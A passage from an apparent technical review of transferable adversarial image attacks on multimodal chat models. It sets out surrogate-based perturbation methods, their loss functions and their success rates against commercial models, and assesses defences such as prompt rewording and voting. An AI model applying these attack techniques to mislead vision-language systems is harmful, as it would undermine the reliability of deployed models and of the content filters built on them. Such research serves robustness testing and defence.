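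These attacks can also work on images other than ordinary photos. In a test on older models, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 97% of chest X-rays with GPT-4o, 95% with Gemini 2.5 and 83% with Claude 3.7. The attack made the models describe an X-ray as some unrelated scene, which a doctor would notice immediately. Changing "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" would be a different and more dangerous attack, and this test doesn't show whether it would work.

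### Matching parts of images

Jia, Qin and colleagues published a stronger attack, called IAU-FOA, in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026). Earlier attacks mostly matched one summary vector per image or crop, which leaves out a lot of detail. IAU-FOA also compares the vectors of individual patches.

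It first groups each image's patches into ten clusters, so that the dog's fur might form one cluster and the grass another. Then it matches the clusters of the perturbed image with those of the target photo using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to pair up two sets. For each surrogate, the cost of the matching is

$$L_{\text{local}} = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij}),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between cluster $i$ of the perturbed image and cluster $j$ of the target photo, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight that the matching gives to this pair. The attack tries to make this cost small while also bringing the summary vectors closer together. A cluster with no good counterpart gets less weight, because forcing a match between a patch of grass and a birthday cake would probably only exploit a quirk of the surrogate.

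IAU-FOA also varies the brightness and colour of the perturbed image. At every step, it computes gradients for five copies, with pixel intensities from a quarter of normal to four times normal and random shifts in colour balance. In a test with 100 pairs of photos and six commercial models, the full attack had an average success rate of 85.5%. The rate fell to 69.2% without the cluster matching and to 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour.

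In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the attack on five newer models with 1,000 pairs each. They compared it with M-Attack-V2 and with MPCAttack, which also combines several types of surrogate. All three attacks used the same five surrogates and a budget of 16/255.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
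| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

These figures are more impressive than they look, because Jia and colleagues required a similarity grade of at least 0.5, which should mean that both descriptions have the same main subject. With 1,000 pairs per model, IAU-FOA's lead is far too large to be chance.

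The attack did better on the six older models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaging 75.0% on 1,000 pairs. However, Jia and colleagues had chosen the attack's settings by testing several values on those same models. They hadn't used the five newer models for this, so 66.7% is the fairer estimate of how well the attack would work on a model it wasn't tuned for.

The drop from 85.5% on 100 pairs to 75.0% on 1,000 pairs probably happened because the 100 pairs were easier, rather than because of this tuning. M-Attack-V2's average also fell, from 63.8% to 53.7%, and MPCAttack's fell from 69.0% to 58.9%. Zhao and colleagues also measured mostly lower rates on their larger set. A result on 100 pairs could easily be 10 points too high, even before allowing for random error.

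### Finding the regions that matter

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tried to improve transfer by choosing where to put the perturbation. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of the photo and asks a multimodal language model to describe what is left. If covering a region changes the description a lot, or makes the model more likely to accept a suggestion about the target, VISTA allows larger pixel changes there. It computes the perturbation on eight surrogates.

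VISTA has two versions. One queries Qwen3-VL, an open model, and doesn't contact the closed model until the final test. The other sends 121 queries per image directly to the closed model. The table shows success rates on 100 pairs, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a similarity threshold of 0.3. FOA-Attack is the 2025 predecessor of IAU-FOA.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
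|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, questions to Qwen3-VL | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questions to the closed model | 97% | 85% | 70% |

In tests on 100 pairs, VISTA showed no detectable advantage over the older attacks on GPT-5 or Gemini. It may convey less of the target photo. GPT-5's description contained at least two of the three target keywords for 63% of M-Attack's images, but only 35% to 39% of VISTA's.

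The gain on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much larger, and it seems to come from the map of important regions. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the map, the second version's success rate fell from 70% to 19%. But the low rates for the older attacks are hard to reconcile with the results of Jia and colleagues, who measured 42.5% for M-Attack and 47.4% for FOA-Attack on the same Claude model. Jia and colleagues used the stricter similarity threshold, which can only lower a success rate, so scoring doesn't explain why their figures are higher.

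Different surrogates might explain the difference in results. Jia and colleagues ran the older attacks on their own set of five surrogates, and the results for Claude 3.7 show how much the choice of surrogates can matter. IAU-FOA reached 74.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any map of important regions. The map may therefore work well when the surrogates are a poor match for the closed model, but an attacker with better surrogates may not need it.

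The two studies also differ on which company's model is easier to mislead. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured M-Attack success rates of 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Jia and colleagues measured 30.9% and 42.5%. The stricter threshold probably accounts for much of the difference on Gemini. In the 1,000-image test by Li and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced M-Attack's success rate on Gemini 2.0 from 76% to 44%. One attack in one study is not enough evidence to rank commercial models by robustness.

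### Are newer models harder to mislead?

The tests of commercial models define success differently, so their results can't be compared directly. The 22% on Bard in 2023 counts any wrong object, the 95% on GPT-4o in 2025 counts a loose resemblance to the target photo, and the 66.7% on five models in 2026 counts a match in the main subject. These figures are therefore not evidence that attacks improved quickly before the models began to catch up. The main tests of the last two years all used a budget of 16/255, but they differ in most other respects.

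| Test | Surrogates | Largest test (pairs per model) | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| VISTA | 8 | 100 | 0.3 |
| IAU-FOA | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 |

A better way to look for a trend is to follow one attack across several generations of models. M-Attack's developers have tested it on many models with 100 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.3. Its success rate on OpenAI's models was 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 98% on GPT-5, then fell to 40% on GPT-6 Astra. On Anthropic's models it rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Google's it rose from 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

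GPT-4o graded the older models' descriptions and GPT-6.1 Sol graded the newest models', which complicates the comparison. A stricter or more lenient grader could shift all the results in one direction, but it couldn't make OpenAI's models look much more robust and Anthropic's much less robust at the same time. AttackVLM's success rates were also close to zero under both graders, so the newer one doesn't seem to give high scores to unrelated descriptions.

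The tests by Jia and colleagues support the trend for OpenAI's models. With the same pairs and scoring, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 45.4% of images with GPT-5.5 but on only 24.5% to 32.3% with the three GPT-5.6 models. The rate fell slightly from 72.3% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.9% with Claude Opus 5, and rose slightly from 52.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.3% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

OpenAI's newer models therefore seem harder to mislead with attacks computed on CLIP and similar surrogates. The reason could be deliberate training against such images, or a new vision encoder that has less in common with CLIP. If it is the encoder, an attacker who found a better surrogate would recover much of the earlier success rate. Attacks have been improving, which suggests this could happen. IAU-FOA succeeded more often on GPT-5.6 Sol (61.4%) than M-Attack-V2 did on the older GPT-5.5. Jia and colleagues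 didn't test GPT-6.

### From a changed description to a yes-or-no answer

None of these four studies asked the commercial models yes-or-no questions about the attacked images, so any conclusion about such answers is indirect. The automatic grading seems sound. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had 300 results checked by people, who agreed with the grader on 93.7% of them. But these people were checking whether a description resembled the target photo, which doesn't show how the model would answer a question about one object.

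Keyword matches come closer to this. On the main set of 100 pairs, 69% of GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of the M-Attack-V2 images contained at least one of the target photo's keywords, and 20% contained all of them. If the keywords are "kid", "eating" and "cake", a description could match one of them without mentioning the cake. As long as the main object is always among the keywords, the share of descriptions that mention it is between 20% and 69%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the range is 48% to 99%.

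The lower ends of these ranges, 20% and 48%, are cautious estimates of how often a model would answer "yes" when asked whether the image shows the target label, because models rarely deny an object they have just described. The true rates are probably a good deal higher, since a model may also answer "yes" about an object it left out of its description. The upper ends are less informative, because even AttackVLM's images, which hardly affected GPT-6 Astra, matched at least one keyword in 13% to 14% of cases.

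The model's answer about the true label is much harder to predict. A model that describes the attacked dog photo as "a child eating cake at a table" may still have detected the dog and left it out, especially when the prompt allows only 25 words, as it did in the tests by Jia and colleagues. If asked "Is there a dog in this image?", it might answer "yes". A successful attack on the description is therefore good evidence that the model accepts the target, but weaker evidence that it would reject the true label.

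GPT-4o accepted the wrong label on 27% of images in the yes-or-no test of Feature Tuning Mixup, whereas M-Attack got it to mention at least one target keyword on 82% with the same budget. The first test used conventional classifiers as surrogates, and the second used versions of CLIP. This difference suggests that an attacker could do much better than 27% on GPT-4o with a yes-or-no question. Li and colleagues have published their perturbed images, so checking this would take only two questions per image.

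## The same perturbed images shown to conventional classifiers

In the test of Feature Tuning Mixup, GPT-4o accepted a wrong label for 27% of the images. That figure alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o is easier or harder to mislead than an ordinary image classifier. The comparison requires at least showing both the same perturbed images. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) did this with an attack called UnivIntruder, which they tested on ImageNet classifiers, image search engines and three chat models.

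### One perturbation for every photo

Most transfer attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. UnivIntruder computes a single pattern, known as a universal perturbation, that the attacker can add to any photo. In the main tests, the target label was "hen".

The surrogate is one CLIP model. The attacker needs the target classifiers' list of labels, but not access to the classifiers or their training photos. Xu and colleagues computed the pattern on photos from ImageNet-21k, after removing every category that also appears in the smaller ImageNet-1k.

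For a photo $x$ with label $y$, the attack looks at how the pattern $\delta$ moves the photo in CLIP's vector space, and compares this with the direction from the photo's own label to the target label $y_t$:

$$D_x = E_I(x+\delta) - E_I(x), \qquad D_t = E_T(y_t) - E_T(y).$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. Working with differences mostly cancels out quirks of the photo collection. For example, if many photos have a blue tint, the tint affects both terms of $D_x$, so the pattern doesn't adapt to it.

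The attack then minimizes

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(D_x,\,D_t)}}{e^{\cos(D_x,\,D_t)} + \sum_n e^{\cos(D_x,\,D_n)}},$$

where each $D_n$ is the direction to one of the other labels. The loss is low if the pattern moves photos towards "hen" more than towards the alternatives. When Xu and colleagues left out the other labels, the success rate on ViT classifiers fell from 63% to 14%.

Over 5,000 steps, the program also slightly rotates, shifts and rescales the photos, flips some of them, and blanks out three random rectangles in each. The pattern therefore can't depend on exact positions. Without these changes, the success rate on ViT was only 6%.

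### How often the classifiers answered "hen"

The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to 85% on ImageNet classifiers and up to 80% on chat models. These rates aren't comparable, because the first was measured at a perturbation budget of 32/255 and the second at 16/255. The table shows results for seven classifier families at both budgets.

| Classifier | "Hen" is top label, 32/255 | "Hen" is top label, 16/255 | "Hen" in top five, 16/255 |
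|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2% | 35.0% | 58.1% |
| VGG | 65.8% | 30.6% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet | 85.1% | 49.4% | 69.0% |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4% | 32.9% | 59.2% |
| DenseNet | 80.1% | 38.1% | 60.8% |
| ViT | 63.4% | 14.1% | 75.2% |
| Swin | 40.8% | 12.7% | 95.9% |
| Average | 69.7% | 30.4% | 68.0% |

At the budget that Xu and colleagues used for the chat models, classifiers returned "hen" for 30% of photos on average. ViT and Swin, both transformers (the type of network that language models also use), did so least often. The pattern still affected Swin, putting "hen" among its five highest-scoring labels for 96% of photos, but usually not first.

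"Hen" was also a favourable target. At 32/255, the average success rate was 64% to 69% for "amphibious vehicle", "jeans" and "sombrero", but only 23% for "labrador retriever". ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so the pattern may often have led classifiers to predict the wrong breed. A chat model that answered "a dog" in such a case might count as fooled, but the main chat test used only "hen".

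An attacker who can query a classifier can also use the pattern as a starting point. On ResNet-50, this cut the average number of queries for one query-based attack from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the images needed 12 or fewer.

### What the chat models answered

Xu and colleagues added the pattern to ImageNet photos at ε = 16/255 and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with the prompt "Please concisely classify what is in this image". They sorted the answers into five groups.

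| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Both the target and the true label | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| A third label | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Both, with the target as an unnatural overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Only the true label | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The paper counts the first two rows as successes, which gives rates of 80% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. But for 28% to 38% of the images, depending on the model, the response named both the real object and the hen. Counting only the attacks that replaced the true label lowers the rates to 52%, 34% and 16%.

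Adding up the rows in other ways gives quite different results. Claude mentioned the target, a hen, in 80% of its answers, GPT-4 in 74% and GPT-4o in 78%. Claude omitted the true label from 56% of its answers, GPT-4 from 40% and GPT-4o from 20%. All three models therefore mentioned the hen about equally often and differed mainly in how often they still recognized the real object.

Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is safer than GPT-4, and suggest this is because GPT-4o processes images directly, while GPT-4 relies on a separate image model. But GPT-4o's advantage was in describing the conflicting content. It mentioned the hen at least as often as GPT-4 did, so its image processing doesn't seem to have filtered out the pattern any better.

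The paper describes a sample of 100 images, but all 15 percentages in the table are even numbers. With 100 images, this would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times, so the real sample may have been 50 images. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 16% is 8% to 29%. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude on this measure is too large to be due to chance, even with 50 images.

In the published examples, the models combined the hen with the rest of the picture. Given a monkey behind a wire fence, GPT-4 described a hen in a cage behind wire mesh, keeping the real fence and replacing the animal. It also described three chickens behind a wire fence when the photo showed a pizza, so it may have mistaken part of the pattern for wire. For a photo of a spider, it reported "a hen with a digitally imposed spider web over it", detecting that something was artificial but identifying it as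 the web rather than the hen.

The image search figures use a looser definition of success. The rates of 84% for Baidu and 53% for Google include results that show other birds, or objects that only look a bit like a hen.

### Comparing the two sets of results

For a conventional classifier, the closest equivalent to "only the target" is a top label of "hen". At 16/255, this happened on 13% to 49% of photos, depending on the classifier family. Claude's rate of 52% is slightly higher than that of the most vulnerable family (MobileNet), and GPT-4o's 16% is close to the rates of the two most robust (ViT and Swin).

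If any mention of the hen counts, the rates for the three chat models are 74% to 80%, well above every classifier's top-label rate. But this criterion is easier to meet, because a chat model can name several objects. The classifiers' top-five rate, which averaged 68%, may be a fairer comparison, though a label can be in the top five even with a tiny probability. None of these comparisons suggests that the chat models, as a group, were much harder to mislead than the classifiers.

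The tests also differ in how strictly they score an answer. ImageNet has separate labels for "hen", "cock" and "partridge", so if the attacker's target is "hen", a classifier that returns "partridge" counts as a failure for the attacker. A chat model can answer "a chicken", which a person will probably accept as a hen.

### Older attacks that work on classifiers but not on chat models

Xu and colleagues also tried four older targeted attacks on the chat models, and none succeeded on more than 11% of images. The classifier results at the same budget suggest that these low rates have a cause other than the targets being chat models.

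The table shows success rates at 16/255. Logit Margin, FFT and CGNC used ResNet-50 as the surrogate in these classifier tests, and CleanSheet used a set of small conventional networks. In the classifier columns, an attack succeeds only if the top label is "hen", while the chat columns also count answers that name both objects.

| Attack | ResNet | DenseNet | ViT | Swin | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
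|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit Margin | 7.2% | 16.5% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| FFT | 26.1% | 39.3% | 1.8% | 9.5% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| CGNC | 39.1% | 50.7% | 3.7% | 10.1% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| CleanSheet | 13.6% | 21.9% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 5% | 4% | 11% |
| UnivIntruder | 35.0% | 38.1% | 14.1% | 12.7% | 80% | 64% | 54% |

CGNC beats UnivIntruder on ResNet and DenseNet but fails almost completely on GPT-4o. It also does badly on ViT, even though ViT has the same labels as ResNet. The four older attacks generally do about as badly on ViT and Swin as on the chat models. These attacks work best on networks that resemble their surrogates, and chat models apparently don't. A conventional surrogate can still work against a chat model, as ViT did for Feature Tuning Mixup.

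One of the paper's examples shows that a classifier's confidence is a poor predictor of a chat model's answer. FFT's version of the monkey photo made a VGG classifier give "hen" a probability of 81%, but GPT-4 still described a monkey. With UnivIntruder's version, VGG gave "hen" a probability of only 35%, yet GPT-4 described a hen. Xu and colleagues chose this single picture to illustrate their attack, but the result is consistent with the averages.

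### Defences that Xu and colleagues tested on classifiers

The same paper tests several defences against UnivIntruder, but only on conventional classifiers. The most effective was adversarial training, which perturbs the training photos and teaches the network to label them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories, it reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to between 15% and 30%. On eight robustly trained ImageNet classifiers, "hen" was the top label for only 6% to 12% of photos. Xu and colleagues note that adversarial training could be prohibitively expensive for models the size of GPT-4.

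Other defences try to clean up the image or adjust the network's activations at test time. The table shows three of them on ImageNet.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean photos | Accuracy on perturbed photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 79.1% → 18.7% | 71.1% → 64.8% | 5.8% → 27.4% |
| IG-Defense | 83.4% → 11.2% | 76.2% → 52.3% | 5.1% → 31.3% |
| TPAP | 70.6% → 0.6% | 69.8% → 32.4% | 7.5% → 5.2% |

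With TPAP, the classifier labels almost none of the photos as hens, but it doesn't get better at recognizing what they show. It makes other errors instead, even on clean photos. DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image generator, does the least damage to clean photos, but the classifier still gets only 27% of perturbed photos right.

Hiding the exact list of labels from the attacker hardly helped. When the attacker had only paraphrases like "jet-powered aircraft" for "airplane", the success rate fell by no more than 5 points. Xu and colleagues also tried to detect the perturbation by checking whether CLIP's vector for an image changed after blurring, compression and similar edits. This didn't work because the scores for clean and perturbed images overlapped too much.

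### Images built to defeat a robust classifier

In the reverse comparison, a chat model labels images that are already known to fool a classifier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* with GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was unusually robust for its time and labelled 93.68% of clean photos correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, its accuracy was 73.71% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, which means it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test photos. The researchers gave the attacked versions of those 2,629 photos to GPT-4V along with the ten possible labels, and let it reason before answering. GPT-4V labelled 1,160 of them correctly, or 44%.

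The classifier scored zero on these images because Bartoldson and colleagues had picked only ones it got wrong. AutoAttack had computed every perturbation against that classifier, not GPT-4V. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that GPT-4V is more robust. It only suggests that the perturbations don't fully transfer.

The 44% also does not measure how much the perturbations affected GPT-4V, because there is no score for the clean versions. A chat model may misread some CIFAR-10 photos even without perturbations, since they are only 32 pixels wide. The selected photos are probably also harder than average, since the classifier gets about 630 of the 10,000 wrong even without an attack.

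People found the images difficult too. Three members of the research team labelled the same 2,629 images, and their scores averaged about 64%. After comparing the answers of the three people and GPT-4V, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had destroyed the object or turned it into something else. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the classifier, so some of the classifier's errors may be reasonable descriptions of the altered images.

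Images that fool a weak classifier usually look normal to people. A robust classifier is harder to fool with meaningless texture, so attacks on it tend to change the picture in ways that people also notice. A chat model's errors on images made to fool a robust classifier are therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable the chat model is to changes people can't see.

### Perturbations from a small network

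In *Are LMMs Robust to Small Image Perturbations?*, Prach (2025) tested Phi-4-multimodal, an open model from Microsoft, on CIFAR-10. To save computing time, Prach computed the perturbations on a small conventional network and checked whether they transferred, rather than using the model's public weights for a white-box attack.

The prompt listed the ten categories, and Phi-4-multimodal completed a sentence with one word. It classified 86.9% of clean photos correctly, compared with about 93% for the small network. The model occasionally answered with a word that wasn't on the list, such as "boat" or "ghost". Prach counted these answers as errors, including "boat" for a ship, which was wrong only because it wasn't on the list.

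The test measures a perturbation by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, instead of limiting each pixel value separately. The small network's accuracy fell below random guessing at an L2 norm of 0.3, which is about 1.4/255 per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photo. Phi-4-multimodal needed larger perturbations, and the published examples go up to an L2 norm of 2, or about 9/255 per value.

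The attack was again optimized for the other system, so the result does not establish that the multimodal model is more robust. Prach calls the result only an upper bound on the model's robustness, because much smaller perturbations that fool the model probably exist. Some of the larger perturbations also changed what the photo showed.

Niklas Bunzel of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology ran similar tests on ChatGPT's image captions. *Transferrability of Adversarial Attacks from Convolutional Neural Networks to ChatGPT4* (Bunzel, 2023) reported that "initial but limited experiments" supported the idea that PGD attacks computed on conventional networks transfer to ChatGPT. The 2025 conference version, *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks from Convolutional Neural Networks to Variants of ChatGPT4*, covers several versions of the model and instead describes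 the attacks as "partly transferable". Other kinds of attack had little effect in both versions of the paper. This agrees with the UnivIntruder paper's results for older attacks, though Bunzel's abstracts give no success rates to compare.

### Why transfer attacks can't rank robustness

The success of a transfer attack depends on both how vulnerable the target is and how closely it resembles the surrogate, so a single success rate isn't enough to separate the two effects.

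In the UnivIntruder paper, whether ResNet or ViT classifiers looked more robust depended on the surrogate model. At 32/255, FFT succeeded on 82% of images for ResNet classifiers and 27% for ViT when the surrogate was ResNet-50. With CLIP as the surrogate, the rates for the same classifiers were 9% and 24%.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) shows the same effect for models that match images with captions. The table gives PGD's success rates when a model has to find the right caption for a perturbed image.

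| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP (ViT) | CLIP (CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 94.8% | 33.8% | 21.9% | 24.0% |
| TCL | 40.4% | 98.2% | 21.7% | 24.1% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 10.0% | 12.5% | 82.6% | 21.9% |
| CLIP (CNN) | 8.0% | 11.6% | 13.5% | 92.5% |

Each model looks by far the weakest when the attacker uses it as the surrogate. A tester with only the first row would call ALBEF fragile and both versions of CLIP fairly robust, but the third row suggests that ALBEF is the most robust of the four.

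How robust a single chat model looks also depends on the attack. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) attacks AI agents that have to respect price limits. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 13% with Qwen-VL as the surrogate, 16% with LLaVA-1.6, 41% with both, and 45% with more surrogates added. The paper describes these figures as rounded and only indicative, but GPT-4o was the target throughout, so the roughly threefold increase came from changing the attack. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) likewise finds that using more surrogates raises success rates on conventional classifiers, multimodal models and GPT-4o.

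Klause and Bunzel (2025) study this dependence in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*. They hope designers can estimate a new network's vulnerability by comparing it with existing ones. Such an estimate would apply to attacks computed on those existing networks, and an attack computed on a better surrogate could still defeat the new one.

A comparison can be just as misleading when the tasks differ as when the surrogates differ. Cui and colleagues report that multimodal models lost only 8.10% of their performance on ScienceQA under attack, while their "visual counterparts" lost 99.73%. But only the multimodal models could also use the text of the questions.

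To compare the two kinds of system fairly, a tester would need to attack each with full access and similar effort, using the same photos, budget and set of labels. Outsiders can do this only with open models.

### Differences that don't depend on the attack

Some of the differences in these tests come from the systems themselves. A chat model can name both the hen and the monkey, though a conventional classifier's probabilities can contain similar information. For UnivIntruder's monkey photo, VGG gave 35% to "hen", 26% to "partridge" and 9% to "marmoset", a small monkey. A program that uses only the top label discards the other probabilities, although the split between birds and monkeys might have been a warning.

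A chat model can also say that part of an image looks artificial, as GPT-4o did unprompted on 24% of UnivIntruder's images. For comparison, ten volunteers with experience in adversarial robustness judged the perturbation invisible in 64.5% of samples at the same budget. An ordinary ImageNet classifier cannot report the alteration because it has no label for "a monkey with a hen pattern over it". A content filter could send images that draw such remarks from a chat model to a person for review, but a filter that only searches the reply for the word "hen" will treat GPT-4o's warning as a detection of a hen.

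Chat models also sometimes refuse to answer, as Llama 3.2 did in the Feature Tuning Mixup test. A conventional classifier does so only if its developers add a rule for rejecting uncertain images. A refusal prevents a wrong label, but an attacker may still succeed if the system lets through any image it can't classify.

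## How wording and reasoning change the answer to the same image

A chat model's answer depends on the question as well as the image, so someone who suspects an attack can ask about the same image again in other words, or tell the model to reason before it answers. Cui and colleagues found that attacks do less damage when the question isn't about the attacked object. Later experiments tested whether asking a different question about the same object also helps.

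### Perturbations that work with many prompts

When an attacker computes a perturbation through the full model, the gradient depends on the prompt, so the perturbation may work for "Is there a cat in this image?" and fail for "Does this photo show a cat?" Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, measured how well these perturbations transfer to other prompts. They had full access to three early open models (OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP) and used a perturbation budget of 16/255. They tried to make the model answer "unknown" to every prompt and counted only exact matches as successes.

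They compared three ways of computing the perturbation. The first uses a single prompt, and the second uses ten. The third, CroPA, also uses ten but makes them harder to attack along the way:

$$\min_{\delta_v}\ \max_{\delta_t}\ L\left(f(x_v+\delta_v,\ x_t+\delta_t),\ T\right).$$

Here $x_v$ is the image, $x_t$ is the prompt, $T$ is the target text, and $L$ is low when the model is likely to output that text. The program changes the image to lower $L$. Every few steps, it also changes the vectors that represent the prompt's words to raise $L$. The attacker discards the prompt changes at the end, so the finished image has to work with ordinary prompts.

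The table shows the success rates on OpenFlamingo.

| Method | General questions | Questions about the specific photo | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| Ten prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| CroPA, ten prompts | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

A perturbation computed for one prompt mostly fails on others. Computing it over ten prompts largely fixes this, and using more than ten added little. Success also depends on the text the attacker wants the model to output. On classification prompts, the CroPA attack succeeded 92% of the time when that text was "metaphor" but only 30% when it was "not sure".

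CroPA's perturbations carried over to other prompts much better than to other models. The success rate for transfer was about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and close to zero between models with very different designs.

An attack can change a model's answer without making it mistake a dog for a cat. The model may answer "unknown" to everything, or it may say "yes" to "Is there a cat?" only because the attack has made it favour the word "yes". A tester could check for this bias by asking about an unrelated label, or by asking "Is this photo free of cats?" A model that simply favours "yes" would probably say "yes" to this too, contradicting itself, while one that detects a cat should say "no". Transfer attacks computed on CLIP or a conventional classifier involve no question, so they can only work by changing the image features. Rewording the question should therefore help less against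 them.

### Combining the answers to several questions

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), short for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, uses rewording as a defence. A language model that doesn't see the image rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions about single visual facts. The multimodal model answers all 15. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five combined answers decides the final answer.

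How much a vote helps depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a tester asks about each attacked photo in five wordings, and each answer is wrong 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k} \approx 0.163.$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 30% to 16%, and nine wordings would cut it to 10%.

But the model reads the same corrupted features every time. Suppose instead that the perturbation has changed the features of 25% of the photos so thoroughly that every wording gets a wrong answer. On the other 75%, each wording fails independently one time in 15. A single question still has an error rate of 30%, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.30. The majority is now wrong on

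$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.0027 \approx 0.252$$

of the photos. Nine wordings would bring this down only to 25.0%. The vote removes nearly all the errors that come from the wording and none of those that come from the features.

Taking a majority vote over several answers can make errors more likely. If each answer is independently wrong 75% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong about 90% of the time.

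Xu, Luo and Liu tested PDA on LLaVA-1.5 with white-box PGD at ε = 2/255. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects, and on VQA v2. SemanticSmooth is an older method that asks the question in ten wordings and takes a vote on the answer, without splitting the question up.

| Method | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked | VQA v2, clean | VQA v2, attacked |
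|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 62.5% | 24.8% | 86.2% | 44.5% |
| SemanticSmooth | 63.8% | 27.6% | 85.0% | 45.2% |
| PDA | 75.8% | 57.0% | 87.1% | 75.4% |

PDA's 57.0% score on ImageNet-D may be only 7 points better than random guessing. In the paper's examples, the model chooses between two labels, such as "jeans" and "t shirt", and if the whole test works this way, guessing scores 50%. The 24.8% score without PDA would then mean the attack was steering the model towards the wrong label, and a defence could gain 25 points just by disrupting the attack. The gain on VQA v2 is better evidence that PDA recovers correct answers.

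On ImageNet-D, the attack must mislead the model less often with the new questions than with the original one, because voting alone can't explain the gain. With two labels, the right one needs at least three of the five votes. If each answer were still right only 24.8% of the time, pictures would average 1.24 correct votes, so the right label could win on at most 41% of them.

Small changes in wording don't seem to be enough, since SemanticSmooth gained only 3 points. A version of PDA that uses less compute skips the simpler questions but rewrites the options, for example replacing "jeans" and "t shirt" with "lower body wear" and "upper body wear". In a separate run, this raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet-D pictures from 26.8% to 57.0%. The perturbation may have pushed the model towards the word "jeans" more than it changed what the model recognized in the picture.

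An attacker who knows about PDA can compute the perturbation over many wordings, as Luo and colleagues did. Xu, Luo and Liu tried this too, and PDA's accuracy fell only to between 53% and 55% on ImageNet-D and between 70% and 74% on VQA v2. Stronger perturbations probably exist, though, because the attack that averaged over both rewordings and simpler questions was never the strongest. On VQA v2 it left accuracy at 74%, compared with 70% for the attack that averaged over simpler questions alone, and on ImageNet-D averaging over rewordings alone worked slightly better. A good search that accounted for PDA's full procedure should have done at least as well as one that accounted for only part of it.

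The paper also has no white-box attack on LLaVA-1.5's encoder alone. Such an attack doesn't depend on the question, and the one by Mei and colleagues nearly halved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQA v2 at the same budget. Xu, Luo and Liu tried perturbations computed on a surrogate encoder, but these were weak. They left accuracy on ImageNet-D at 58% without PDA and 62% with it.

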